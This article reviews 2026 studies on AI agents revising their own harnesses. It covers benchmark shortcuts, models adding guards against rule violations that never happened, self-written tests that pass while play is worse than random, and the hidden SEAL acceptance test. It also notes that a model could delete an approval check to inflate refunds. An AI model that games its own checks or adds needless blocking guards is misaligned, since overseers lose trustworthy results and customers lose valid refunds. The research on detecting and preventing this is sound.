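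Ding and colleagues studied 25 combinations of model, benchmark and method, and 21 showed a significant gain on the practice tasks. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%, leaving a remainder of 32%. An AI agent looked for the shortcuts and a person reviewed its proposals, so the division depends partly on judgment. The agent and the reviewer may also have missed some shortcuts, which would make the remainder too large. For two combinations on software tasks, Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to the remainder, yet the new harness did worse than the old one on unseen tasks.

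One shortcut appeared in a multiple-choice mathematics test. In 21 of the 35 practice questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and the option stating this was right every time. All three evolution methods produced harnesses that used this pattern. One small model, with its evolved harness, correctly answered all 53 unseen questions that had an option of this kind, but only 22 of the other 71. Testing on unseen questions therefore doesn't catch a shortcut if those questions contain the same pattern.

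In another case, the loop produced a 503-line program that finished every practice task in ALFWorld, a simulation of household chores, without calling the language model. Ding and colleagues count this as overfitting because the program depends on fixed wording and on lists of where objects usually are. But a shop might want such a program for a refund system whose formats rarely change. Whether relying on a pattern is overfitting depends on whether the pattern will still hold where the harness will run.

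### Gains on new tasks

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides more encouraging evidence. Nine models took turns revising a harness for the same agent, with 160 tasks for practice and 448 others for the final test. The original harness scored 29.7. The version revised by GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.3, close to the 47.5 scored by harnesses built by people.

Sol's version gained 32.8 points on web research, 11.0 on general agent tasks and only 3.2 on office tasks. The original harness had just a command shell and a way to submit an answer, so Sol gained a lot on web research by adding tools for searching and reading the web. Office work depends more on specialized procedures, which the models struggled to discover. Huang and colleagues also selected tasks on which better harnesses had scored higher in earlier trials, so a gain this large is unlikely on an ordinary mix of tasks. They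 ran each model once.

Harness evolution also helped on ARC-AGI-3 when the agent could revise its harness while playing a game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* reports that, compared with keeping the starting harness fixed, this raised average RHAE from 43.3 to 77.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 21.1 to 38.2 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The agent kept tools and notes that suited the game it was playing, so these gains don't show that the revised harness would help with a different game.

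Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested that directly in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each built an ARC-AGI-3 harness three times, starting from an almost empty project. Each model then revised its harness twice, each time after seeing its results on the same five games. Lehmann and Vahdati ran all 81 versions on those five games and 20 others, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

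The two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the five practice games but by only 2.80 on the other 20. The 95% interval for the second figure runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true average effect could be a useful gain or nothing. Individual results varied widely. The score of one of Sol's harnesses rose from 29.2 to 53.6 after one revision. Another's fell from 44.0 to 22.0 after two, while its cost per game dropped from $31 to $7.

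The models changed the harness every time, although they were allowed to leave it alone. Choosing whichever of the three versions had done best on the practice games would have raised the average gain on the other games to 4.53 points and reduced the number of harnesses that got worse from 12 to 5. Lehmann and Vahdati thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. Still, a developer loses little by keeping the old version and comparing it with the new one before switching.

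Evo-Bench's larger gains are compatible with these small ones. A model can improve results on almost every task by adding an obviously missing tool, but a harness that already has the basics is harder to improve. A shop's refund agent probably already has the basics.

### Guards against faults that never happened

A model that looks for failures may find some that don't exist. *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed models the records of a simple board game and asked which guards to switch on. One guard blocked violations of a "special rule", but no such violation could occur in those records, and every move was labelled "legal".

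The models switched on this guard in none of the 60 runs where the records had no particular pattern. They switched it on in 15 of the 60 runs where some games happened to contain a repeated square, and cited violations that had never happened. Repeating a position matters in chess, so the models had probably applied a rule from games they knew. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15 cases, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general.

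Each of three changes reduced the number to zero: using patterns that don't resemble a known game rule, adding a sentence saying that the list of rules was complete, and asking which guards the records justified instead of telling the models that they were looking at failed games, as the original prompt had.

The neutral wording wasn't enough to keep out the unnecessary guard when the models worked in a loop that could only add guards. If the loop accepted any change that didn't lower the score, 11 of 60 runs had the unnecessary guard after four rounds. Requiring a higher score reduced this to 2 of 60, and in both runs the guard was added together with useful ones. When the model had to point to a real failure that a guard prevented, the loop still accepted the useful guards but never the unnecessary one.

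The extra guard did nothing in this game because there was nothing for it to block, but a guard like it could do real harm in a shop. A model might notice that several customers had each received two valid refunds in a month, and add a guard against repeat refunds. If the practice cases include no customer with a second valid claim, the score won't fall, even if the guard would block valid refunds. The shop should therefore ask for a past case that each new guard would have prevented, and have a person confirm that it was a real mistake.

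### Keeping the acceptance test out of reach

The problem is worse if the model that revises the agent also writes its tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had seven models each write a program to play each of five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could change both the program and the tests that scored it. At the end, all 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 played worse than random moves under conditions the models had not seen.

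A model that misunderstands the game will often put the same misunderstanding into the tests, even if it isn't cheating. Two attempts to make the models' own tests stricter often didn't help. One allowed only changes that made the tests harder, and the other required the program to beat a trivial opponent.

Guo and colleagues propose an acceptance test called SEAL, which the model can neither read nor change. In each round, the harness runs the current program and the proposed one on hidden games. If the current program scores *b* and the proposed one scores *c*, the harness accepts the change when

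c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

The constants δ and ρ allow for small differences due to chance. The model receives only the harness's decision to accept or reject its change. After a rejection, the old program and its old tests stay in place.

On the game Breakout, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models tested. Gemini 3 Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0. When Guo and colleagues revealed the hidden scores after a rejection, five of the six models did worse and the other did the same. A model that sees the score can start working toward it. Each average comes from three runs with a wide range, so the size of each difference is uncertain.

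Much of SEAL's benefit may come from being able to restore an earlier program. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of proposed changes, programs averaged 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A version that used only the model's own tests, but restored the old program after a rejection, averaged 13.9. An easy first step for a shop is to keep every earlier version of the harness. The shop should also keep the approval check out of the files the model may edit, since the model could raise the number of completed refunds by deleting the check.

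Using a hidden test to select changes can still make an agent worse. In one run, SEAL accepted a change that raised the hidden test score from 12.7 to 14.2, while actual performance fell from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the agent kept the worse program. A shop could build its hidden test from past refund requests, but it would have to check the recorded decisions first. If staff wrongly refused some requests and nobody corrected the record, the test would penalize a harness for paying those refunds.
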